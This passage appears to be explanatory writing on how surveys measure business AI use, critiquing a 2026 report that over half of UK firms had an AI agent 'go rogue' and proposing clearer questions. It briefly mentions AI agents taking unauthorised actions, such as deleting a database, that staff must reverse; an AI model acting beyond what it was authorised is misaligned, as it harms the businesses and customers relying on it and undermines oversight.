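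Statistical offices have the most dependable figures on how many businesses use AI, because they survey large samples and publish their questions. In September 2025, the UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 23 per cent of businesses used some form of AI, based on its Business Insights and Conditions Survey. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Both shares have probably risen since.

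Survey wording affects such figures. In 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. A manufacturer whose only AI agent pays invoices could reasonably have answered no. These questions also cover only whether businesses use AI, so the answers do not show whether anyone checks its work or could take over from it.

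*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), published by TechRadar in September 2026, reports that the agents affected the firms' business or their customers. The underlying survey appears to come from Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI and benefits if companies worry about losing control of their agents.

The headline can't be true of UK firms in general unless AI use has grown extraordinarily fast. Even if the share of businesses using AI had doubled in the year after the official survey, it would still have been below half, and many of those businesses would have used a chatbot rather than an agent. The respondents therefore probably came from larger companies or ones that already used agents. The figure's reliability also depends on how many people answered, how they were chosen and what "gone rogue" meant in the question. The phrase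 could cover anything from a deleted database to an email in the wrong tone.

A clearer question would be, "In the past 12 months, did an AI system take an action that nobody had authorised and that staff had to reverse?" Firms could still report only what they had noticed, so a company with no logs might answer no despite having worse failures than a company with good logs that answered yes.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence of skill. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the Polish colonoscopy study, said its results surprised him, according to Fortune (2025). Hydro could truthfully have told a surveyor in February 2019 that it had a plan for a cyberattack. A survey of waterworks would do better to ask when each person on the night shift last ran the process by hand, and for how long. An auditor can check those answers against the plant's logs, unlike reports of how confident someone feels.
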